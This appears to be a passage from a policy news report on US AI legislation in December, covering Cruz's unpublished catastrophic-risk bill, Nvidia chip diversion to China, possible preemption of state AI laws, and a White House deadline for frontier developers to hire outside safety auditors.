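By December 4, Cruz had not published the text of his catastrophic-risk bill, and there was no public sign of a markup on it or on the SANDBOX Act. Democrats had little reason to hurry, because in January they would have the chair and more votes. Cruz had only a few weeks left to set the terms of a committee vote.

Congress spent much of the week on another AI issue, the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Senators of both parties questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about it at a hearing on December 3. The scandal gave the chip-export measures proposed for the defense bill an urgency that Cruz's bill lacked. The Banking Committee planned to question Lutnick on December 17.

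The defense bill, still pending on December 4, was also the last obvious bill that could be used to preempt state AI laws before the new Congress. There was no public sign that party leaders planned to repeat the previous year's attempt to attach a ban on such laws.

The White House kept acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues reported that its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If the companies comply, Democrats will start the new Congress with audits under way, but with no law that sets standards for the auditors or stops the administration from dropping the requirement.
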